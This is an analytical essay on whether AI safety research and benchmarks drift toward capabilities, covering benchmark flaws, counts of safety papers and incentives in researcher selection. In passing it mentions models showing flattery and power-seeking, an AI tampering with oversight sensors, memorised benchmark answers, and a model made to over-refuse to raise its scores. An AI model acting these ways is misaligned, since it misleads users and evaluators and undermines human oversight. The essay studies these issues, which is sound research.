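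*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes that several of their creators have reported more misbehaviour or greater vulnerability in more capable models. The reviewers did not check these reports themselves, but the reports support the view that models can become more capable without becoming safer, as Ren and colleagues found for flattery and power-seeking.

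Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Knowledge correlated at 0.85 with the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour as harmless among their first nine models, but at 0.16 among 20. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared across 18.

They found a cruder fault in R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

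**F1 = 2π / (1 + π)**

For R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent. A developer could move up this ranking without improving either capability or safety.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks, and found that the benchmarks don't measure a single thing called safety. One factor explained 47 percent of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77 percent. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they concede that they can't clearly tell from the data whether there are two factors or three. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

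Scores on the benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests agreed closely with one another but disagreed with scores on the one that rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Averaging all eight therefore counts refusal several times, so a company could raise its average by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

### Knowledge tests written by safety researchers

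Safety researchers created several of the tests used to define capability. Hendrycks led the creation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects. For years, nearly every developer reported an MMLU score with each new model. MMLU is also one of the 12 tests that Ren and colleagues used to calculate their capability score, so the measure they used to detect safetywashing depends partly on a test that the same researchers created.

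MMLU doesn't fit the definition of drift, because it was introduced as a measure of knowledge and remained one. A critic could still argue that safety researchers should not supply the industry with capability benchmarks. But someone else would probably have written a broad knowledge exam soon enough, since the format is simple and exams for people already existed in every subject.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people can't easily answer by searching the web, is closer to a case of drift. The paper that introduced it says it "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", but developers mostly use it to show how much science a model knows. Ren and colleagues argue that many scalable oversight methods tested on such data are repackaged ways of getting better answers.

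An oversight experiment needs questions that are too hard for the supervisor, and a more capable model will naturally answer more of them, so the correlation between GPQA scores and general capability is not a good reason to reject the dataset. The experiment should test whether the supervisor's judgement improves while the model stays the same, which a comparison across models can't measure. A company that reports only the model's own GPQA score has not tested oversight.

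### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. In each task, a model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to repair the code. The repair counts as successful if it passes tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for the Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, because a model that can do long software tasks unaided might also be able to act independently in dangerous ways. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark understated models' abilities because some tasks were vague and some tests rejected correct repairs. A warning system should avoid such underestimates above all. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. It rejected 68 percent of the tasks and published 500 of the rest. The score of GPT-4o, its leading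 model, rose from 16 percent to 33 percent without any change to the model.

The theory of impact was that better measurement would lead to better decisions about release. Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. But OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the medium level of autonomy, so a high score could not stop a release by itself. At most, it could prompt the company to look for signs of the next level.

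In the safety report for its o1 model, OpenAI listed SWE-bench Verified scores of about 41 percent among its measurements of risk. Companies soon also began to quote such scores as a selling point, since customers want a model that can repair software. By February 2026, the test had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

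In that announcement, OpenAI explains why it stopped reporting the score. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve, and it found serious faults in 59 percent of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. These roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. Epoch AI had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

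The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. Versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, occasionally word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one of them, the model's written reasoning described a later version of the software that had the option the hidden tests required. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that contamination was likely because the tasks came from public websites.

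The two announcements, 18 months apart, show a change of emphasis. The first opens with the Preparedness Framework and ends with catastrophic risk. The second opens with the industry's use of the benchmark to measure progress and mentions the framework in one sentence. Between them, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved long-range autonomy to a list of risks that did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI never announced that the benchmark had stopped being a safety test, and it still described tracking coding ability as an important part of the framework. The change in emphasis is fairly good evidence of drift in how people used the benchmark, though the measurement work was careful throughout.

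### FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies trends in AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems were secret, so most people assumed that no AI company could see them. On 20 December OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath for its new model, o3, and on the same day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for support.

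In January 2025 a contractor objected in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying, and that some might have refused to take part if they had. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had forbidden Epoch to name OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

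Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Besiroglu's first reply had implied that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. So nobody outside OpenAI had yet been able to confirm the record score using problems whose answers the company lacked.

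Readers on LessWrong asked what harm OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems could do, given how many hard problems the company already had for training. The most useful answer was that owning the problems lets OpenAI test dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever change raises the score, whereas a single grading by Epoch only shows how good a finished model is. This repeated testing speeds up research even if no model ever trains on the problems. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

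One critic called the arrangement a betrayal, because some contributors had probably hoped to create clear warning signs of dangerous AI. Another reader explained the critics' argument but disagreed with it. He guessed that informing the world about AI progress did more good than the acceleration did harm, partly because he cared more about how abruptly AI would improve than about when it would improve.

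Epoch AI itself had never promised to slow AI down. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation is neutral on whether advancing AI is good, and that it will take on projects that speed AI up if their main purpose is to inform the public. By this standard FrontierMath did not drift. Epoch's failure to tell its contributors about the arrangement was a different fault, and it left them to make their own assumptions about the benchmark's purpose. Sevilla promised that for future benchmarks Epoch would disclose the funders, keep ownership and give all AI companies equal access.

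Coefficient Giving, a large supporter of AI safety research, has continued to fund Epoch AI. Epoch's *Our funding* lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, and nearly $23 million in October 2026 for general support.

### Mechanize

In 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that creates data for training AI to automate jobs. Its product directly advances capabilities. People who had supported Epoch to reduce risk did not welcome this use of the skills and reputations they had helped build.

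The founders openly decided to do something else, so this is a change of goal, not drift. It still belongs in an account of what Epoch produced, because a research organisation's outputs include the people it trains. Sevilla replied that staff hold varied beliefs and naturally leave to act on them. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. The effects of one departure in each direction may not cancel out, but the departures suggest that expertise in measuring AI is about as useful for building it as for making it safe, and that a funder who pays for such expertise therefore has little control over where it ends up.

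### Effects on releases, policy and capabilities

Tests of dangerous capability have a role in safety policy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. Applying this rule requires a way to measure capability. Ren and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can guide policy by showing what models can do. A high correlation with capability is not a defect in a test built for that purpose.

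It is harder to find a decision that SWE-bench Verified or FrontierMath changed. By design, SWE-bench Verified could not block a release. Sevilla wrote that the bet on FrontierMath had succeeded because it had become a popular measure, but popularity is an early step in the theory of impact. An official or a company must then learn something from the score and act differently. Epoch has repeatedly worked with the UK's technology department to inform the department's policies, which makes those later steps plausible for Epoch's work as a whole.

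There is equally little evidence that these tests accelerated AI. Companies were already competing on the original SWE-bench before OpenAI cleaned it up, and they had strong commercial reasons to improve at coding. Some of the later gains came from models remembering answers, and OpenAI concluded that rising scores no longer reflected real improvements in programming. Part of the effort to raise scores therefore added little capability.

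FrontierMath could offer a better comparison because, according to Epoch AI, only OpenAI had access to the problems. If this access was valuable, OpenAI's models should have improved at mathematics faster than its rivals' models, beginning around the time it received the problems. Nobody in the LessWrong discussion tried to check this. Even a clear lead would be hard to interpret, since a company that pays for a mathematics benchmark is probably investing in mathematics in other ways too.

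Developers' interest in a benchmark depends largely on whether customers want what it measures. Skill at coding and mathematics sells products. Companies don't advertise that their chatbots know how to make nerve agents, so WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge and is scored so that having less of it is better, is unlikely to become a target in the same way.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions can stand in for the whole of several benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97 to 99 percent. They recommend using such short tests throughout a model's development to catch changes that make it less safe early. This seems harmless for a test of refusals, but a short test of a dangerous capability that customers would pay for would give developers the same rapid feedback that critics feared from FrontierMath. An outside evaluator can avoid most of this by keeping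 the problems private and grading only finished models, and the public can still learn how capable those models have become.

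## What share of AI safety papers addresses catastrophic risk

Critics chose the research programmes described so far, often because the programmes had turned out badly. Counts of papers avoid that problem by covering whole conferences or companies. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), one of the latest counts, seems to support the critics. It identified 2,182 safety papers among the 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to cause harm.

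Someone else could count the same papers and report 44 percent, or even 100.

### One set of papers, many percentages

The share depends on what counts as a safety paper and what counts as addressing catastrophic risk. Safety papers could include all work on making AI reliable, even at classifying blurry photographs, or only work on very capable systems that people might misuse or lose control of. A paper could count as addressing catastrophic risk because it studies a behaviour that might lead to catastrophe, or because its methods might one day help prevent one.

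Silva and Oduro sorted their safety papers into 19 topics and also found 4,226 papers on AI ethics. The table regroups their figures, and only the 1.3 percent is their own result.

| What counts as addressing catastrophic risk | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of safety and ethics papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities, biorisk | 28 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
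| The above, plus scalable oversight, monitoring, strategy, theory of ideal agents, and models deliberately trained to misbehave | 205 | 9.4% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| The above, plus interpretability | 966 | 44% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Every safety paper | 2,182 | 100% | 34% | 3.1% |

Each row is defensible. Even the last is, because Silva and Oduro had already defined safety as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Including interpretability makes the share nearly five times as large, so the answer depends largely on whether interpretability research reduces catastrophic risk, which its own practitioners disagree about.

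The figure of 28 is probably too low even by a strict standard. Each paper was assigned only one main topic, so a paper on whether jailbreaks can extract instructions for a biological weapon would probably be counted as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and left out of the figure.

### Counts with a broad definition of safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, covers the most research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language safety articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312 percent over that period, but the rest of AI research was also growing quickly. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave the same 2 percent for 2017 to 2022.

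ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time on the sample. They used these rules to label a much larger set and trained a classifier on the results. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes research that helps AI systems do their job in the real world with minimal side effects, which covers robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the field objected to this kind of broadening and others welcomed it.

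ETO's definition is "broad by design", but it leaves out some work on catastrophe. An article about how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count, because the effect is too indirect. Research agendas don't count either, and policy papers are less likely to count.

ETO has since updated its data but has not published a new overall share. Its figures suggest a share of a little under 3 percent. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024 and puts them at 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all.

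The apparent increase may not be real. In the previous edition, about 13,500 safety articles, or 30 percent, had American authors. The new edition replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year, so that count should have risen. It fell, most likely because ETO revised its database between editions.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read the papers themselves. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a variant of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They removed papers that concerned only one narrow application or did not give safe AI as a motivation, which left 383.

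Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on systems that resist correction and the few that directly discuss existential risk. This is partly due to the search terms, because "robust" is an ordinary word in statistics and brings in a lot of work on noisy data. The review also excludes the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, as they acknowledge.

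To study who does safety research, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, using search terms such as "language model" and "transformer". They filtered these with a list of safety words, including very general ones like "testing" and "evaluation", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI model to screen the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about 12 percent of the original set.

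Strauss and colleagues were mainly interested in harms from products already in use. Keyword searches for subjects like medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion matched only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities', counting safety and non-safety papers together. Their categories also can't show how much of the work concerns catastrophe, because "alignment" covers everything from making a chatbot helpful to stopping it from seeking power.

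Strauss and colleagues mention in a footnote that the database also seems to lack the InstructGPT paper, which had 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI research they did include.

### Counts with a narrower definition

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams included only research relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They went through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched for preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them by hand, using a language model as a check. An earlier version missed relevant papers because of a programming error.

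All 80 papers address large-scale risk, because that was a condition for inclusion. The largest group, 39 percent, was about improving human feedback methods such as RLHF. Another 24 percent were about interpretability, 13 percent about robustness, and 11 percent about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Three papers studied power-seeking, one studied models deliberately trained to misbehave, and none studied control.

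Strict criteria like those that gave 1.3 percent at conferences would include the evaluations, the power-seeking papers and the one on misbehaving models, or 13 of 80 (16 percent). The categories don't match exactly, and 13 is a small number, but the difference is large. One likely reason is that Delaney and colleagues counted company reports and preprints, whereas Silva and Oduro counted only main-programme conference papers. Both counts included very little published work on control.

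Delaney and colleagues also asked what research the companies had reasons to do. They predicted that research on misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design might progress slowly without outside support. Silva and Oduro later found three conference papers on misbehaving models and 19 on interactions between systems, which is consistent with the prediction.

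Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, this search had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter the 11,831 papers it found, which left 6,442. By their keywords, 44.6 percent of these were purely about safety, 45.9 percent purely about ethics, and 9.5 percent mixed.

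About 83 percent of co-authorship links joined people in the same category, but 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had published in more than one category. The safety keywords range from "existential risk" to "validation", so the 44.6 percent figure is a poor measure of how many papers address catastrophic risk.

Silva and Oduro used language models throughout. One DeepSeek model read all the titles and abstracts and picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second rated how central safety was to each, and they dropped the papers in which it was a side note. To check the ratings, they had a Google model repeat the work on a sample and calculated Cohen's kappa:

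**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. κ was 0.89 for picking out safety and ethics papers, but only 0.46 for deciding whether the concern was more than a side note. On that second question, the two models agreed on 85 percent of papers, but they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance. An author reviewed 34 of these disagreements and sided with the DeepSeek model in 29, which is reassuring. Still, the models agreed least on how much a paper is about safety, which is the judgement that matters most for drift.

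### Why the counts don't measure drift

Most of these figures combine several years, so they can't show change over time. Silva and Oduro do give yearly figures for safety as a whole, which rose from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 conference papers, also finds that safety and robustness were among the fastest-growing topics. These results show that the field grew, but not that researchers within it changed direction.

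The share of safety papers on catastrophic risk can fall even if no researcher moves away from the subject. Suppose established researchers publish 100 papers a year, half of them on catastrophic risk. Newcomers then add 400 papers a year, a tenth of them on catastrophic risk, while the established researchers' output stays the same. The share drops from 50 percent to 18 percent, although the number of papers on catastrophic risk rises from 50 to 90.

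*A genealogy of AI safety* is a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, such as important papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Philosophical and strategic work fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, but the number of such events per year rose. There were six among the nine events in the first period, which lasted nine years, and about five among the 82 events, excluding grants, in the last, which covers two and a half years. The dataset's compiler warns that the numbers also reflect how much effort went into collecting events from each period.

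What counts as a safety paper also changes. In the same dataset, preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became standard practice in machine learning. Safety research appears to boom if these papers are still counted, and reclassifying them would make the field look smaller even if every researcher carried on as before.

Leaving work out of a count can also create an apparent trend. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share classified as safety rose at OpenAI and fell steeply at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate website, which Finke's program had apparently not searched. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable,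 so nobody can work out from public sources what fraction of their research is about safety.

Staff estimates come closer than paper counts to measuring effort, since one paper may take a week and another a year. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates staff for individual research agendas, but its ranges are wide. By its estimates, the group reverse-engineering networks could be anywhere from less than twice to nearly seven times the size of the group doing pragmatic interpretability. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They also expect to change their categories from year to year, which makes editions hard to compare.

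The field is growing by around 20 percent a year, according to the website of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, but Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. If both figures are roughly right, many of the new papers probably come from people outside the community the reviewers follow, and their arrival would be growth rather than drift.

Finally, a paper's framing doesn't show what effect the research will have. Silva and Oduro found that 37 percent of safety abstracts don't describe any harm, which fits the complaint that safety research has turned into ordinary machine learning. They also report that safety became more central to safety papers as the field grew, which suggests the opposite. Both findings come from abstracts, and an abstract that never mentions catastrophe may describe a method that later helps prevent one. Researchers can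 also easily add a sentence about existential risk to an unrelated paper.

### The case for a broad field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh favor a wide range of topics. They argue that treating safety as mainly about existential risk discourages researchers who care about it for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt the existential risk a reason to resist safety measures. They see AI safety as a continuation of older work on aircraft and medicines, in which engineers learned to build reliable systems by dealing with ordinary failures. They also want research on existential risk to continue.

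Others go further and say the field neglects people whom AI is already harming. Strauss and colleagues found only 6 company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots. Families had already sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Silva and Oduro found no safety paper that named Black communities in its abstract. Because their definition classes most research on social bias as ethics, they also checked the wording of 254 papers about race. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The rest did not, even when safety measures had caused the harm, such as toxicity filters that disadvantaged speakers of African American English.

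Strauss and colleagues partly blame the companies' priorities on an ideology of existential risk, while critics of drift think the same companies do too little work on existential risk. Both groups are largely talking about the same papers, on alignment training and model testing. This research looks speculative and remote from users to people worried about present harms, and like product development to people worried about catastrophe. Both complaints could be correct, since a company has its own commercial reasons to do such work.

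The argument for a broad field is convincing, but it doesn't show whether a particular effort has drifted from its purpose. A researcher who makes medical software more reliable is doing useful work and doesn't need to relate it to superintelligence. A foundation that gave money to prevent catastrophe, however, can reasonably ask whether its grantees still work on that, even if the wider field is healthy. A government also can't infer from 1,282 safety papers in one year that researchers are dealing adequately with the worst risks.

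### A study that could measure drift

A better study would fix its criteria before looking at any results. Coders would first decide whether a paper is about safety, and then score its connection to catastrophic risk:

- 0 if the paper does not mention such a risk
- 1 if the risk appears only as background
- 2 if the paper studies a behaviour or capability that its authors link to catastrophe
- 3 if it also tests a step in a stated theory of impact

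The researchers would publish the results for several cut-offs, as in the table above, so that readers could choose the definition they prefer. They would cover the same sources every year, including preprints, company reports and forum posts, and code all the years together with the same instructions. If they used a language model, they would run the same version on every year, since a newer model might classify the same abstract differently.

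Coders should score each paper without seeing its authors, institutions, conference or date, so that they cannot favour a famous laboratory or look for the decline they expect. Blinding would be imperfect, because a paper that tests GPT-4 reveals its approximate date. At least two people would independently score each paper in a sample. The sample would have to include papers on which the language models agreed, because Silva and Oduro's human check covered only disagreements and so could not catch mistakes that both models made. It would also need extra papers from rare topics, because 400 safety papers chosen at random would include only about five from the four topics in the 1.3 percent.

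To distinguish drift from growth, the study would follow the same researchers and groups over time and report newcomers separately. In the example with 500 papers, this would show that the established researchers had not changed.

Even then, papers show only what researchers chose to publish. The most informative part of the study would use funders' documents to follow a sample of projects from proposal to final result. For, say, 200 grants made to reduce catastrophic risk, evaluators would record the stated purpose, the theory of impact, if there was one, and every major change of plan. They would note whether anyone openly decided on each change, whether it served the original purpose less well, and whether anyone outside the project used its results. If 30 percent of the projects had drifted, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points. That is precise enough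 to tell whether drift is common or rare, but not to rank subfields.

Ordinary machine learning grants would make a useful comparison group, because all research changes course to some extent. If safety projects strayed from their stated purpose no more often than other projects, drift would not be a particular failing of AI safety research. The study would still not show what would have happened without each project.

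Proposals are also an imperfect record of what researchers intended, because applicants may exaggerate a project's relevance to catastrophic risk to get funding and then do the work they had always planned. This would look like drift even though their plans had not changed. Evaluators could catch some of these cases by comparing each proposal with the applicants' earlier publications, and by interviewing applicants in confidence at the start of the project, before they have results to defend.

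## Publication, hiring and status as causes of drift

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, December 2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offers one explanation for why researchers would move away from catastrophic risk without anyone deciding to. He thinks most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival is likely to depend on them. He takes this as given, pointing sceptics to earlier arguments for it, and attributes it more to who stays in the field than to what anyone in it believes.

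### Selection and flinching

Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a short training programme or get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Bob works on debate. A few months later Alice understands her problem much better, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither has acted unreasonably. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but they can hardly tell whether that progress matters.

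A made-up example illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field each year, half to work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, half of the people on hard problems leave the field, as do a tenth of those on easy ones. The field levels off at 600 people, of whom 100 work on hard problems. If newcomers instead choose problems in the same proportions as the people already there, the share working on hard problems keeps falling toward zero. The field drifts toward easy problems even though nobody switches from a hard problem to an easy one, so a study that followed only the people who stayed would miss the drift.

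As Wentworth points out, the model implies that the field would favour the easy problems whether or not they are the wrong ones.

Wentworth tells a similar story about companies. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to general AI and also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views could be stretched to justify racing, and these become the company's official position. The version that reaches the staff supports racing more than the thinker himself does. Wentworth names the characters Sam, Eliezer and Paul, so readers know whom he has in mind. The story fits what happened with GPT-2 fairly well, since Paul Christiano opposed scaling it up but his work on human feedback gave others a reason to do it.

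Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers tend toward easy problems before anyone has rewarded them for it. His third character, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify the switch by saying that the full problem is impossible, that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will deal with the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful. Wentworth believes that if someone argues her out of one reason, she will soon give another.

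This second model is much harder to test than the first, because someone with a good reason to begin with the easier version would say exactly what Carol says. A funder could at least check the selection model's prediction about who leaves.

### Replies to Wentworth

Readers disagreed about whether Carol is typical. One thought that about 90 percent of the alignment researchers they knew did work that seemed useful for the main problem. Another had met 100 to 200 safety people in two years and found that the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable things. The two readers may have met different people.

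Leo Gao of OpenAI made the strongest reply, arguing that capabilities research has the same fault. He guessed that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Gao argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like an attempt to solve it. Critics had long dismissed neural networks, for example, as shallow pattern matchers that avoided the real problem of intelligence.

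Wentworth answered that he minded the popularity of useless work more than its quantity. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in capabilities research too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the scaling laws paper when it came out.

Gao is right that a field can waste most of its effort and still succeed. But people building language models eventually found out who had been right, because the larger models wrote visibly better text. Wentworth makes a similar point about cancer research, where clinical trials sort the useful ideas from the rest. Safety researchers can't run comparable trials on AI systems that don't exist yet.

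Another reader, reviewing the post a year later, thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". This is a good objection, because work on a problem reduces no risk if nobody can make progress on it. The same reader had guessed earlier that alignment researchers had lost about as much by persisting with hopeless approaches as by choosing easy ones.

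Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says can see a way into the hard problems, and to keep them mostly apart from the existing field. He blamed university effective altruism clubs for supplying too many ordinary undergraduates. But at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, undergraduates made up only about 20 percent of participants over roughly four rounds, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups also brought in fewer applicants than personal recommendations, social media or online courses did. These figures weaken his account of recruitment but not the selection model, since a professional on a short grant also has to show results.

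### What the median researcher can judge

Wentworth has also argued that an idea spreads through a field according to what its roughly median researcher can judge. If most psychologists can't spot bad statistics, badly analysed studies become famous even though a few psychologists notice the errors. He expects that a sudden large increase in government funding would similarly bring into alignment people whose standards of success have nothing to do with solving the problem, and that they would soon decide what gets attention and then who gets grants.

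One objection is that people can often recognise good work that they could not have done. An average engineer can see that someone else's aeroplane flies. Another is that influence is unequal, so a laboratory head or a funder may matter far more than the median researcher.

A more serious objection is that the median researcher may already know the field's work is weak. One commenter recalled a researcher saying, before psychology's replication crisis, that most work in the field had shaky foundations but that this was how the game was played. If that attitude was common, recruiting cleverer people would not have helped much, because researchers could already see the problem and gained nothing by acting on it.

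### The cost of choosing by publishability

On all these accounts, people choose projects by something other than impact. A short calculation shows how much this could cost. Give every possible project one score for its impact, meaning its net value V = S − kC, and another for its publishability, meaning how well it produces results that reviewers and employers reward. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and call the correlation between them ρ. If researchers carry out the top fraction q of projects by publishability, then

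**average impact of the chosen projects = ρ · φ(z) / q**

Here z is the cutoff that a fraction q of projects exceed, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The average publishability of the chosen projects is φ(z)/q. Each standard deviation of publishability comes with ρ standard deviations of impact on average, so multiplying φ(z)/q by ρ gives the chosen projects' average impact.

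For the top 10 percent of projects by publishability, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.175, so their average publishability is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ, the correlation between publishability and impact, is 0.2, their average impact is only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. It would be 1.75 if researchers could observe impact directly and chose by it. When they select by publishability instead, about 17 percent of the chosen projects are in the top tenth by impact, compared with 10 percent under random selection.

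| Correlation ρ | Top 50% chosen | Top 10% chosen | Top 1% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impact is visible) | 0.80 | 1.75 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.53 |

If ρ is negative, the chosen projects are worse than average, and stricter standards make them worse still. Selection quickly becomes strict when several rounds use the same standard. If a fellowship, a grant and a job each accept one candidate in five, only 0.8 percent get through all three.

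A negative ρ is quite possible for safety research. Suppose that safety gains and added capability are unrelated across projects, that both vary by one standard deviation, and that reviewers like them equally. Then

**ρ = (1 − k) / √(2(1 + k²))**

where k is the harm done by each unit of added capability. If k is 0.5, ρ is 0.32, and the most publishable projects are better than average. If k is 1, ρ is zero. If k is 2, ρ is −0.32, and the top tenth by publishability average 0.55 standard deviations below the mean. So someone who thinks that extra capability does little harm has good reason to trust conferences, and someone who thinks it very dangerous should be wary of what they reward.

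The calculation assumes that both scores are normally distributed and that the relation between them is linear. But a handful of projects may matter more than all the others together, in which case the average matters less than whether those few are selected. The calculation also assumes that rejected projects never happen and that publishing a project doesn't change its impact. The value of 0.2 for ρ is only an illustration. Measuring ρ would require observing impact, and if people could do that, they wouldn't need to choose projects by publishability.

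### Data and testimony

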